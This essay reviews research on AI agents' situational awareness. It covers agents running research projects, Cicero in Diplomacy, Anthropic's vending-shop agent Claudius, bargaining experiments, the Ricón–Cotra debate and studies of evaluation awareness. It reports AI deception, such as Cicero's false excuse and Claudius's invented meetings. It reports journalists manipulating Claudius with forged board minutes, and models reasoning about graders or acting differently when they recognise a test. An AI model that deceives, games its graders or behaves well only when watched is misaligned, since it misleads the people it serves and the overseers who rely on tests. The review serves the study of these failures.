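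Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the agents didn't understand how much they could do in the remaining hours. Language models learn from text written by people, and a person with three hours left can do little more than correct a paper's references. An agent can read and edit the whole paper hundreds of times in a few hours. If this explanation is right, the agents knew how much time was left but underestimated their own speed. A brief could state how much an agent can do in an hour, but the researchers did not test whether that would help.

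A second system made the opposite mistake and spent its money too quickly. When the researchers repeated the experiment on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol, they used a program that restarted the agent whenever it stopped early. The agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out ideas, began testing a promising one on a larger scale only when the money was running low, and had a few hundred dollars left for writing. Though the program could keep the agent from quitting too soon, it had no way to divide the money sensibly between the stages of the project.

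The papers would probably have failed even if the agents had used their time better. The graders objected mainly to hand-picked data, poorly chosen experiments and conclusions that didn't follow from the results. Software reviewers had raised many of the same objections while the agents were still working. In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They therefore had good evidence that their papers were failing and enough time to start again.

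The researchers believe that more time would have produced longer papers with the same faults. They did not measure this, and they disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. But the graders' comments support this judgment about the papers.

Forgotten instructions were a clearer case of lost situational knowledge. The researchers gave each agent one paid review from the best reviewing tool available, but only one agent used it. Both agents also exceeded a nine-page limit, which would have led the conference to reject their papers unread. A short program that counts pages could have caught this mistake. The agents acknowledged some instructions early on and later ignored them, perhaps because the instructions were lost when the system compressed the agents' context to make room.

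A software fault provides weak evidence about how forgetting affected the agents' work. It forced the researchers to restart one agent's session 14 times and the other's five times, and each restart erased some of what the agent had accumulated. Both runs showed the same failures, and Kirgis and colleagues saw no difference in paper quality that they could attribute to the restarts. However, the agents were working on different questions, and one comparison can't rule out a moderate effect.

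The agents also knew they were being tested, because the researchers had told them so and shown them the grading criteria. Their papers still fell short. No agents worked without this information, so we can't tell from the experiment whether it helped a little, had no effect or made them too cautious.

AI companies report more success. Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic cites Claude's rising success rate in open-ended coding sessions, as judged by a language model. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Such figures measure how much work gets done, so they can't show how much worse the systems would have done if no researcher had told them which question mattered, which machines they could use or what the team had already tried.

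### A diplomat with no life outside the game

Strategy requires knowledge of other people, which is easy to confuse with self-knowledge. Cicero, a program Meta presented in 2022, shows how far an agent can get when it knows a lot about others and little about itself. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, so a player who trusts the wrong ally can lose a country's worth of territory in one turn.

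Cicero predicted each player's moves from the board and the conversation so far, and chose its own moves based on those predictions. A language model then wrote messages consistent with the moves Cicero planned and the moves it sought from other players. In 40 anonymous online games, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top tenth of players who had played more than one game.

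To negotiate in the game Diplomacy, Cicero had to estimate whether France would keep a promise to Germany. It also needed some facts about itself, namely which country it was playing, what it planned to do and what it had told each ally. An offer to support an ally's attack does harm if the player doesn't intend to send the army. These facts about itself were all in the game's records or in Cicero's plan, so its designers could pass them to the part that wrote the messages.

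Cicero, an AI that played the negotiation game Diplomacy, did not need to know that it was a program. According to a survey of AI deception by Peter Park and colleagues, its servers once failed for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. This was false, but people give answers like that in online games, and the truth might have made allies less willing to trust it. The same falsehood could do much more harm outside a game, for instance if a business partner needed to know whether the outage would happen again.

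Cicero was a specialised system, and Diplomacy has fixed rules. Later general models know far more about the world but do not always learn from their own experience. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch AI experiment in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played a complex board game and kept notes on what they had learned. The models were no better after 30 attempts, even though the notes gave them information about their past play.

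### A shopkeeper in a blue blazer

Running a shop is a less closed kind of strategy, because customers can lie and the owner's wishes can change. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose stock, set prices and dealt with customers. Claudius kept notes on things like its balance, because the shop's full history would not have fitted into its context window.

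Claudius's net worth fell from roughly $1,000 to around $770, according to Inc.'s *That time AI ran a passive income small business*. Some of its mistakes came from facts it lacked or had wrong. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up, though a brief could have given it the correct one. It also quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, which it could have found by searching. Its net worth fell most steeply when it bought many of the cubes to sell at a loss.

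In other cases Claudius had the information it needed. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. Another customer pointed out that it was selling Coke Zero for $3 next to a fridge full of free ones, but Claudius changed nothing. When an employee questioned the point of a discount for Anthropic staff, who made up 99% of its customers, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

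On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with a Sarah at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. When a real employee corrected this, Claudius threatened to find another supplier. Overnight it claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in The Simpsons. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

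Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry a parcel, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. It then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes recorded a meeting that never happened, in which the security staff told it that somebody had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was a person. After repeating this explanation to employees, it went back to running the shop as usual.

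For about a day, Claudius lost track of what kind of thing it was, then recovered through another false belief about itself. Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode. It acknowledges that the set-up was somewhat deceptive, since Claudius was told it was using email when it was using Slack, a workplace chat service. Anthropic also didn't make clear to Claudius that Andon Labs was acting as its wholesaler.

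Anthropic reports no financial loss from the episode in which Claudius believed it was a person. Its ignorance of what cubes cost evidently did more damage to the business. But the false belief did lead Claudius to promise to deliver in person, which it couldn't do without a body. It might still have quoted good prices while holding that belief, because the price of a drink doesn't depend on who sells it.

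### Later shops

A second report, also titled *Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025), describes better results. Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and gave it software to track customers, a web browser and a way to set itself reminders. Claudius could also always see what it had paid for each item. The business added machines in New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare.

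Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was a simple rule that Claudius must check the price and delivery time before replying to a request for a new product. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer waits. The rule supplied facts that Claudius would otherwise have guessed, without teaching it anything about its tendency to guess. However, the rule arrived along with newer models and better tools, so it is unclear from the results how much of the improvement came from information.

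Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled the number of refunds, doubled the store credits, and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, so they shared many weaknesses. An agent that doesn't know its own faults benefits from a supervisor only if the supervisor doesn't share them.

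Both versions of Claudius did badly when customers gave them false information about their situation. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes how nearly 70 journalists tried to outwit Claudius. One of them spent more than 140 messages persuading the Sonnet 3.7 version that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced two hours of free goods. Another cited an invented company rule to demand that it stop charging, and it set every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, which it gave away. By then it had lost more than $1,000.

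The Sonnet 4.5 version held out longer. A reporter then produced forged board minutes suspending Cash's authority and all for-profit sales. Claudius correctly told Cash that the minutes looked fabricated, but after more discussion Cash accepted them anyway, and everything was free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent lost track of its goals because so much conversation had filled its context window.

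In Cotra's terms, Claudius did not maintain a clear understanding of who had power over it. A brief that named the people entitled to change prices would have helped, but the agents already had good reason to reject the minutes and accepted them anyway. Software that accepts a price of zero only from the owner's account would be a more reliable protection, because customers would have to pay even if they convinced the agent that it was a Soviet machine.

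Andon Labs has since tried bigger businesses. In April 2026 it gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a shop in San Francisco, $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. Etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after about five months Luna had just over $60,000 left. The shop had taken in around $20,000, and using Claude had cost about the same amount. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the rent is $7,500 a month. If Luna's budget pays the rent, five months of it comes to $37,500, which is nearly as much as the balance fell. At that rent, the shop might not have been profitable even if Luna had understood its situation better.

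Luna did forget one important fact about its past, that it had written an attendance policy for its staff. One worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and judge whether the worker was still suitable. The policy was in storage the whole time, and a calendar reminder could have prompted Luna to look for it.

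*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days Mona's computation costs at least as much as the café takes in. Lower computing costs would not bring in more customers, but an agent's running cost is a fact about itself that affects which tasks are worth doing. If a long email exchange with a baker would save $5 but use $8 worth of tokens, the agent should accept the baker's first price. It can work that out only if it knows what its emails cost.

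### A buyer that is wrong about its limit

The loss from ignorance is easier to measure in bargaining, because each side has a limit and every deal has a price. Suppose an agent buys goods for a client who would pay at most 100. The minimum prices of the sellers it meets are spread evenly between 60 and 110, and the sellers state them honestly. If a seller's minimum is no higher than the maximum the agent believes it can pay, they agree on the price halfway between the two. Otherwise they make no deal.

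Let *L* be the limit the agent believes it has. It makes a deal with a share (L − 60)/50 of the sellers. Their limits average (60 + L)/2, so the average price is (60 + 3L)/4. The client's average gain per encounter is therefore

G(L) = (L − 60)/50 · (100 − (60 + 3L)/4)

for any *L* from 60 to 110. The table shows what the agent earns for its client with four different beliefs.

| Limit the agent believes it has | Encounters that end in a deal | Average price paid | Average gain per encounter |
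|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 20% | 67.5 | 6.5 |
| 85 | 50% | 78.75 | 10.6 |
| 100 (the truth) | 80% | 90 | 8.0 |
| 110 | 100% | 97.5 | 2.5 |

An agent that believes its limit is 110 makes a deal with everyone, but 40% of its deals cost more than the goods are worth to the client. An agent that believes its limit is 85 misses some good deals but pays much less in the others, so it does better than an agent that knows its true limit. Errors of similar size in opposite directions have very different results. Under these rules, any belief between about 73 and 100 does at least as well as the truth, and the best belief, about 87, earns 10.7.

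The false belief makes up for a crude rule, as it does for Johnson and Fowler's overconfident rivals. An agent that knew its limit was 100 could deliberately bargain as if it were 87 and earn 10.7. It could also adjust if the client's circumstances changed. If the client's true limit falls to 80 and nobody tells the agent that still believes it is 85, that agent earns 0.6 per encounter, while one that knows the new limit earns 2.0 even with the crude rule.

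These figures would change if sellers overstated their limits or came back with a second offer. But whatever the figures, a client can state the limit in a single line.

### What bargaining experiments have measured

Recent experiments on AI bargaining mostly tell each agent its own limit, so they test how well it copes with ignorance of the other side. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) uses a set-up much like the example above. In one of its scenarios, the buyer's limit is a random number between 2.10 and 3.00, the seller's is between 1.20 and 2.10, and each knows only its own. Both name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint.

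*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared language models bargaining over supply contracts with an ideal bargainer that draws the correct conclusions from each offer. When the buyer made the first offer, the models reached agreement 98.4% of the time and captured 94.8% of the possible gains, before counting the cost of delay. But they took about three rounds where the ideal bargainer needed one, and after counting the cost of delay they kept 66.7% of the gains.

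Delay can matter that much even when almost every negotiation succeeds. If each extra round reduces the value of a deal by a fifth, a contract worth 100 in the first round is worth 64 in the third. How fast the value falls depends on the agent's situation, since a factory that has run out of steel can't wait as long as one with a full warehouse. The overall figures don't show whether the models misjudged the cost of waiting, misread the other side or just haggled out of habit.

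Some models reveal information in negotiations that they would do better to keep private. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared people and language models in a negotiation where people typically settled at $230,000, the middle of the range that both sides could accept. Sellers built on three of OpenAI's smaller models often disclosed their lowest acceptable price early, against their instructions. A buyer who learns that a seller would accept $225,000 has little reason to offer more, and two of the models tended to settle at that price whether they were buying or selling. The sellers knew their own limits but gave up the financial advantage of the buyer not knowing them.

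The paper also counts it as a failure that the models, when buying, opened at the seller's lowest price. That seems an excellent opening offer for a buyer, so this part of the evidence is harder to interpret. The models were also small and are now old, and stronger ones may keep secrets better.

In the most realistic test, which used people's own belongings, a short brief was enough for AI agents to do a lot of useful trade. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the company had Claude interview 69 of its employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices. Agents working from these interviews then traded for a week without consulting anyone. In the market whose deals counted, they struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. People rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

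One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already had. The agent had worked out his tastes very well but didn't know he had the snowboard, which he could have mentioned in the interview if asked.

Anthropic secretly ran three more copies of the market, and in two of them it chose at random whether each person's agent used Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The typical item cost $12. One broken folding bicycle went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Each person's interview was the same whichever model represented them, so the gap came from the models' ability.

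People hardly noticed when they had the weaker agent. Of 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. A client who can't see that an agent bargains badly won't correct it, so the outside supervision that can replace an agent's self-knowledge may be missing here.

The prices in the brief seemed to matter more than its tone. Sellers who asked for an aggressive negotiator got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the difference was about $1 and could have been chance. This fits the worked example, in which the agent's belief about its limit determines both the price and the chance of a deal. But sellers chose their own asking prices, so those with better goods may have asked for more.

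Whether an agent presented itself correctly as an AI seems to have mattered little. One agent told another that it was Claude and wanted 19 ping-pong balls as a gift to itself, and it got them for $3. A different agent, which was arranging for its client to spend a day with somebody's dog, apologised for a late reply by saying that it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that it was playing a person on the internet instead of taking its real position into account, but the outing went ahead. Two anecdotes prove little, and the story about a new home could have caused trouble if the dog's owner had chosen a meeting place because of it.

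### The missing experiment

Few studies compare agents with and without facts about their situation while keeping everything else the same. Xu and colleagues' dashboard experiment did, but it concerned a single resource. Anthropic improved its shopkeeper's information, tools and model together, and Kirgis and colleagues gave all their agents much the same information. Other studies attribute failures to ignorance without varying what the agents know. For example, *LiveAgentBench* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents fail to find information on unfamiliar websites because they lack background knowledge, but it doesn't test whether they succeed when given that knowledge. The missing knowledge was also about the websites, not the agents themselves.

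A better experiment would change one fact at a time.

1. Choose some tasks in which the fact changes the best action and others in which it doesn't. The second group shows whether an extra sentence in the brief affects the agent for some unrelated reason.
2. For each run, decide at random whether the brief gives the true fact, a false one or an irrelevant sentence of the same length.
3. Keep the model, tools, memory and budget the same.
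4. At several points, make a copy of the agent and ask the copy what it believes. The original may have worked out the missing fact or forgotten one it was given, and questioning it directly could alert it.
5. Add a group in which the agent doesn't know the fact but software acts on it, for instance by blocking any purchase above the client's limit.
6. Have people who don't know which group a run belongs to grade the results.

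Comparing true with irrelevant sentences would measure the value of knowing the fact. Comparing false with irrelevant sentences would show whether a wrong belief is worse than none. The software group would show whether the agent itself needs the fact or whether it is enough for the rest of the system to have it.

Negotiation is the easiest setting to test first. Researchers could tell different buyers that their limit is 85, 100 or 110, tell others nothing, and score them all against a true limit of 100. Thousands of short negotiations would be inexpensive to run. Researchers could also vary the penalty for delay without changing the price range. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) already offers a controlled setting of this kind. It keeps limits private and is meant to separate the effect of hidden time pressure from that of an easier price range.

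Research is much harder to test this way. An experiment needs about 385 independent runs in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that telling the AI a fact about its situation raises its success rate from 50% to 60%. At the $3,000 in model credits that Kirgis and colleagues allowed per run, those 770 runs would cost about $2.3 million, not counting processors or expert graders. Detecting a rise from 50% to 80% would take only about 40 runs per group. A cheaper option is to test single stages of a project, such as dividing a budget between trying out ideas and confirming the best one.

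It is also hard to test whether an agent needs to know what it is, because a model can't easily forget what it learned in training. Researchers could instead tell some agents that they are AI systems, tell others that they are human employees, and tell the rest nothing about what they are. They could then ask the agents what they are to see which ones accepted what they were told. The tasks should include some that a person and a program should handle the same way, such as pricing a drink, and some that they should handle differently, such as deciding whether to offer to bring it upstairs.

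## Would training produce situational awareness even where tasks do not need it?

Many tasks don't require an AI system to know what it is, but training may teach it anyway. José Luis Ricón and Ajeya Cotra argued about this in 2022 and 2023. Ricón thought ordinary training would give a system no reason to form a concept of itself, while Cotra expected such a concept to develop by default. For language models that work as agents, the evidence since then mostly supports Cotra's view. But this evidence shows more about whether models recognise their situation than about what they do with that knowledge.

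### The dispute between Ricón and Cotra

In Cotra's scenario, a model called Alex would constantly come across clues about itself. People would talk to it and rate its answers, and their ratings would reveal what they knew and wanted. Its developers would want it to automate machine learning research, so it would have to understand how people build models like it. The developers would probably also tell it that it was a model, to make it a better assistant.

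Ricón replied in *Set Sail For Fail?* (2022) that this would only teach Alex about models in general. Alex could explain machine learning, suggest a better design for a model, or use the readings from a training run to decide whether to stop it, without realising that Alex is itself a model. A doctor can likewise diagnose a fracture from an unlabelled X-ray without realising that it is her own.

In 2023 Ricón set out the argument for the opposite view in four steps.

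1. A concept of itself helps a model earn more reward in some cases.
2. Some setting of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, would give it situational awareness.
3. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights to improve the model's score, will find that setting.
4. The model will therefore end up with situational awareness.

He thought step 1 was the weakest and gave two reasons to doubt it. First, developers may settle for a system without situational awareness if it delivers 99% of what they want and adding situational awareness would take ten times the effort. Second, training could stall before it reached the last 1%.

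Those numbers are invented, and whether developers would stop depends on what the system is worth. In a 2023 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Cotra guessed that GPT-4 had cost about $100 million to train. Spending ten times as much would add $900 million, so the last 1% would pay for itself only if the complete system were worth more than $90 billion. Ricón's argument also assumes that awareness adds a lot to the cost of training. If a model learns most of it from text it has to be trained on anyway, stopping early won't prevent it.

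In the same interview, Cotra agreed that developers could build a system that was very good at science and engineering while carefully keeping it from understanding its training. But she said they were doing the opposite, because a model is more useful if it knows some facts about itself. For example, a model that knows when its training data ended can say that it doesn't know about later events instead of making them up.

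She compared this to arithmetic. A model may memorise that 2 + 2 = 4, but the more kinds of sum it has to get right, the more likely it is to learn how to add. Similarly, a model that has to answer many different questions about itself may develop a real understanding of what it is. Ricón was not persuaded, because GPT-4 could already answer such questions and he saw no sign of anything deeper. He thought the two of them were mostly restating what they already believed.

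The comparison with arithmetic is weaker than it looks. Learning to add is much easier than memorising the answers for all 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers, but a model could memorise its name, maker and cut-off date as a short list. The comparison works better for questions that combine such facts with the current situation, such as whether the model can open a file that the user renamed a minute ago.

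### The pixel that never changes

Ricón's other reason is that models tend not to learn about whatever stays constant during training. He imagines teaching a model to tell cats from dogs with pictures in which one pixel always has the same value. The model won't use that pixel. The machine that runs a model also stays the same throughout training, so he thinks the model won't learn about that either.

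A toy case shows when this is right. Suppose an agent answers questions and may have a web browser. Looking up the answer scores 1 point with a browser and 0 without one, while answering from memory scores 0.6 on average either way. The table gives the average score for three strategies.

| What the agent does | It always has a browser | It has a browser half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always tries to look up the answer | 1.0 | 0.5 |
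| Always answers from memory | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Looks it up only when it has a browser | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Training favours checking a fact only if the fact varies between episodes and affects the best action. The agent gains nothing by checking for a browser if it always has one, but if it has one half the time, checking raises its score from 0.6 to 0.8, so training will favour checking. Developers could also run half the episodes in Ohio and half in Finland, but the agent would gain nothing by knowing which, because the answers are the same in both places.

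A constant fact can still shape what an agent does, even if the agent doesn't keep track of it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Ricón himself says that a driving model will encode the weight of its car, because weight affects how quickly the car responds. But if the weight never varied in training, the model may brake as usual when the car is carrying five passengers.

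The constancy argument works well for a system like AlphaZero, whose only input is a game, but less well for a system that can learn from descriptions and draw conclusions. A person's species never varies during her life, yet she knows she is human because she can compare herself with dogs and statues. A language model can learn about people, dogs and language models from text, and infer which of these its own circumstances resemble.

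*The Reasoning Trap* (2026), a position paper, argues that better logical reasoning will lead to situational awareness. For instance, a model might know that companies put hidden instructions at the start of a chatbot's conversations, see such instructions in its own, and infer that it is a chatbot. If training rewards good reasoning in general, it doesn't have to reward that conclusion for the model to reach it.

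### What varies when developers train an agent

Developers now train agents on many kinds of task. They don't publish all the details, but the following facts plausibly differ in how much they vary and how much they matter.

| Fact about the agent's situation | Does it vary between training tasks? | Does it change the best action in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools it has | Yes | Yes |
| How much time and money it has | Yes | Yes |
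| How its work will be graded | Yes | Often |
| Who the user is and what they want | Yes | Yes |
| Which company made it | No | Seldom |
| Whether it is in training | No | No |

By Ricón's own reasoning, training should teach an agent to keep track of the first four. Evidence about grading supports this. OpenAI found that its o3 model and newer models reasoned more and more about how a task was rewarded, graded or overseen during part of their capabilities training. The increase appeared in games and ability tests as well as safety tests. In o3 it appeared before any safety training, so safety training can't have caused it.

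*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) calls this kind of reasoning "metagaming". It was common even in tasks that only asked a model to fix bugs in code, where the model would consider what hidden tests might check. Very simple coding tasks produced almost none of it.

Training can produce situational awareness that a task doesn't need, because the score differs from the task's purpose. Writing working code doesn't require knowing how it will be graded, but a model that earns reward for passing hidden tests benefits from guessing what they check.

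The constancy argument is strongest for the last row of the table. Every training episode takes place in training, so a model can't earn more reward by telling training from real use. Ricón made much the same point in 2022. A scheming model would most need to know whether it is in training. But this fact would begin to vary if developers kept training a model on its work for real users, as Carlsmith assumes they will. A model might also infer whether it is in training from what it has read about how companies train and test AI.

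### From the butler to the personal assistant

Carlsmith, adapting a distinction from Ricón, separates general information about the world from self-locating information, which is about a model's own place in the world. He finds it very plausible that even models only somewhat better than humans will have a great deal of general information. He is less sure they will have self-locating information, because training text contains a lot about language models but little about the particular model being trained on it.

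Carlsmith illustrates the problem with a sentence in which he tells any model learning to predict it that the model is a language model in training at OpenAI, on a certain server. But he made up the details about the server, and other companies may train models on the same sentence. So even a model that understood the sentence perfectly couldn't safely conclude that it was true of itself.

His robot butler gets its self-locating information from its work instead. Its position and the time change constantly, and its ability varies from job to job, so training would reward it for tracking all three. It could still do the housework without knowing who made it or that it runs on a neural network.

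Carlsmith also considers a personal assistant that works on its user's computer, because he doesn't expect the first advanced systems to be butlers. Developers will plausibly train it with access to the internet, where it can read about the company that built it and how that company trains its models. Similarly, *Situational Awareness is (mostly) here to stay*, a short forum post, points out that people give coding agents whole projects to read because this makes them more useful.

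A model that outputs "I am GPT-4" may only have memorised the right reply. Carlsmith accepts this but is wary of relying on memorisation as an explanation. If a model uses the fact smoothly and consistently in many situations, he thinks the best default explanation is that the model understands it.

### A forecast for the end of 2025

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote that he thought models would more likely than not have human-level situational awareness by the end of 2025. By this he meant, among other things, that they would understand that they are neural networks and how their actions affect the world. Ricón offered to bet against the forecast, but overstated Ngo's confidence in it by describing him as certainly confident.

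The best-known test of such knowledge is the Situational Awareness Dataset, which Rudolf Laine and colleagues published in 2024. According to *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), it tests whether models know facts about themselves, can recognise text they wrote, and can follow instructions that require knowing what they are. In another part, models must judge whether a request, such as one for a lecture on a method of project planning, comes from a test or a real user.

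A capable model can do poorly on this dataset. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model from the LFM family scored 42.4% on it but 88.8% on competition maths problems. The two scores aren't directly comparable, and LFM is not among the most advanced models, so the result is weak evidence about whether Ngo was right.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025 and rated situational awareness "weakly implausible". This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. The study with the best method found evidence against situational awareness, and two studies that favoured it could not separate self-knowledge from memorised text. Stricter scoring would have changed the rating to "highly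 implausible", and more generous scoring could have changed it to "weakly plausible".

### How well models recognise tests

Studies of whether models can recognise a test give more support to Ngo's forecast. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that Joe Needham and colleagues found a strong correlation between models' and people's judgments of whether a scenario was authentic. Signs that a scenario was a test included specialist terms, a tool for submitting an answer and unusually formal conversation.

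Many models internally distinguish tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six publicly available models with 7 to 49 billion parameters and found this distinction somewhere in the internal activity of each.

A model's answers are less reliable than its internal activity as evidence of whether it can recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reworded questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which lowered the accuracy of one small model, Gemma 3 4B, by 7 to 30 percentage points. Some rewordings pushed a model's answers below chance, but a simple classifier that read the same model's internal activity could still tell test prompts from other prompts almost perfectly. The answers alone would have suggested that the model couldn't recognise a test.

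The classifier may have detected only a difference in style, so its success doesn't show that the model knew somebody was testing *it*. A spam filter can separate advertisements from letters without any information about what a spam filter is. Apparent awareness can also depend on formatting. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), one of OpenAI's open models seemed less aware of tests when the researchers changed the template that marks who is speaking.

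Researchers also cannot rely on models' written reasoning to show whether they recognise a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that leading models very rarely mentioned that they might be in a test, but treats this as a lower bound on recognition, because a model may recognise a test without writing it down.

Ngo's forecast therefore looks partly right. By the end of 2025, leading models could say that they were neural networks, and they sometimes recognised when they were being tested. It is unclear whether they did so as well as a person would, partly because Ngo didn't specify a test that could settle it.

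### From recognising a situation to using it

Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 offers some evidence that models act on this knowledge. Its researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it less likely to say it was being tested. In some cases, the model then misbehaved more often in scenarios designed to tempt it. This suggests that recognising the test had been improving its behaviour, though the change could have had other effects.

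Even so, planning around a test takes much more than reacting to one. A cleaner who notices a security camera may work more carefully in front of it, but to plan a theft she would have to find out who watches the recordings, remember it for weeks and choose a night when nobody will check. Tests in which a model classifies single prompts measure something like noticing the camera. They don't show whether the model would keep using that knowledge over a long task or combine it with a goal of its own.
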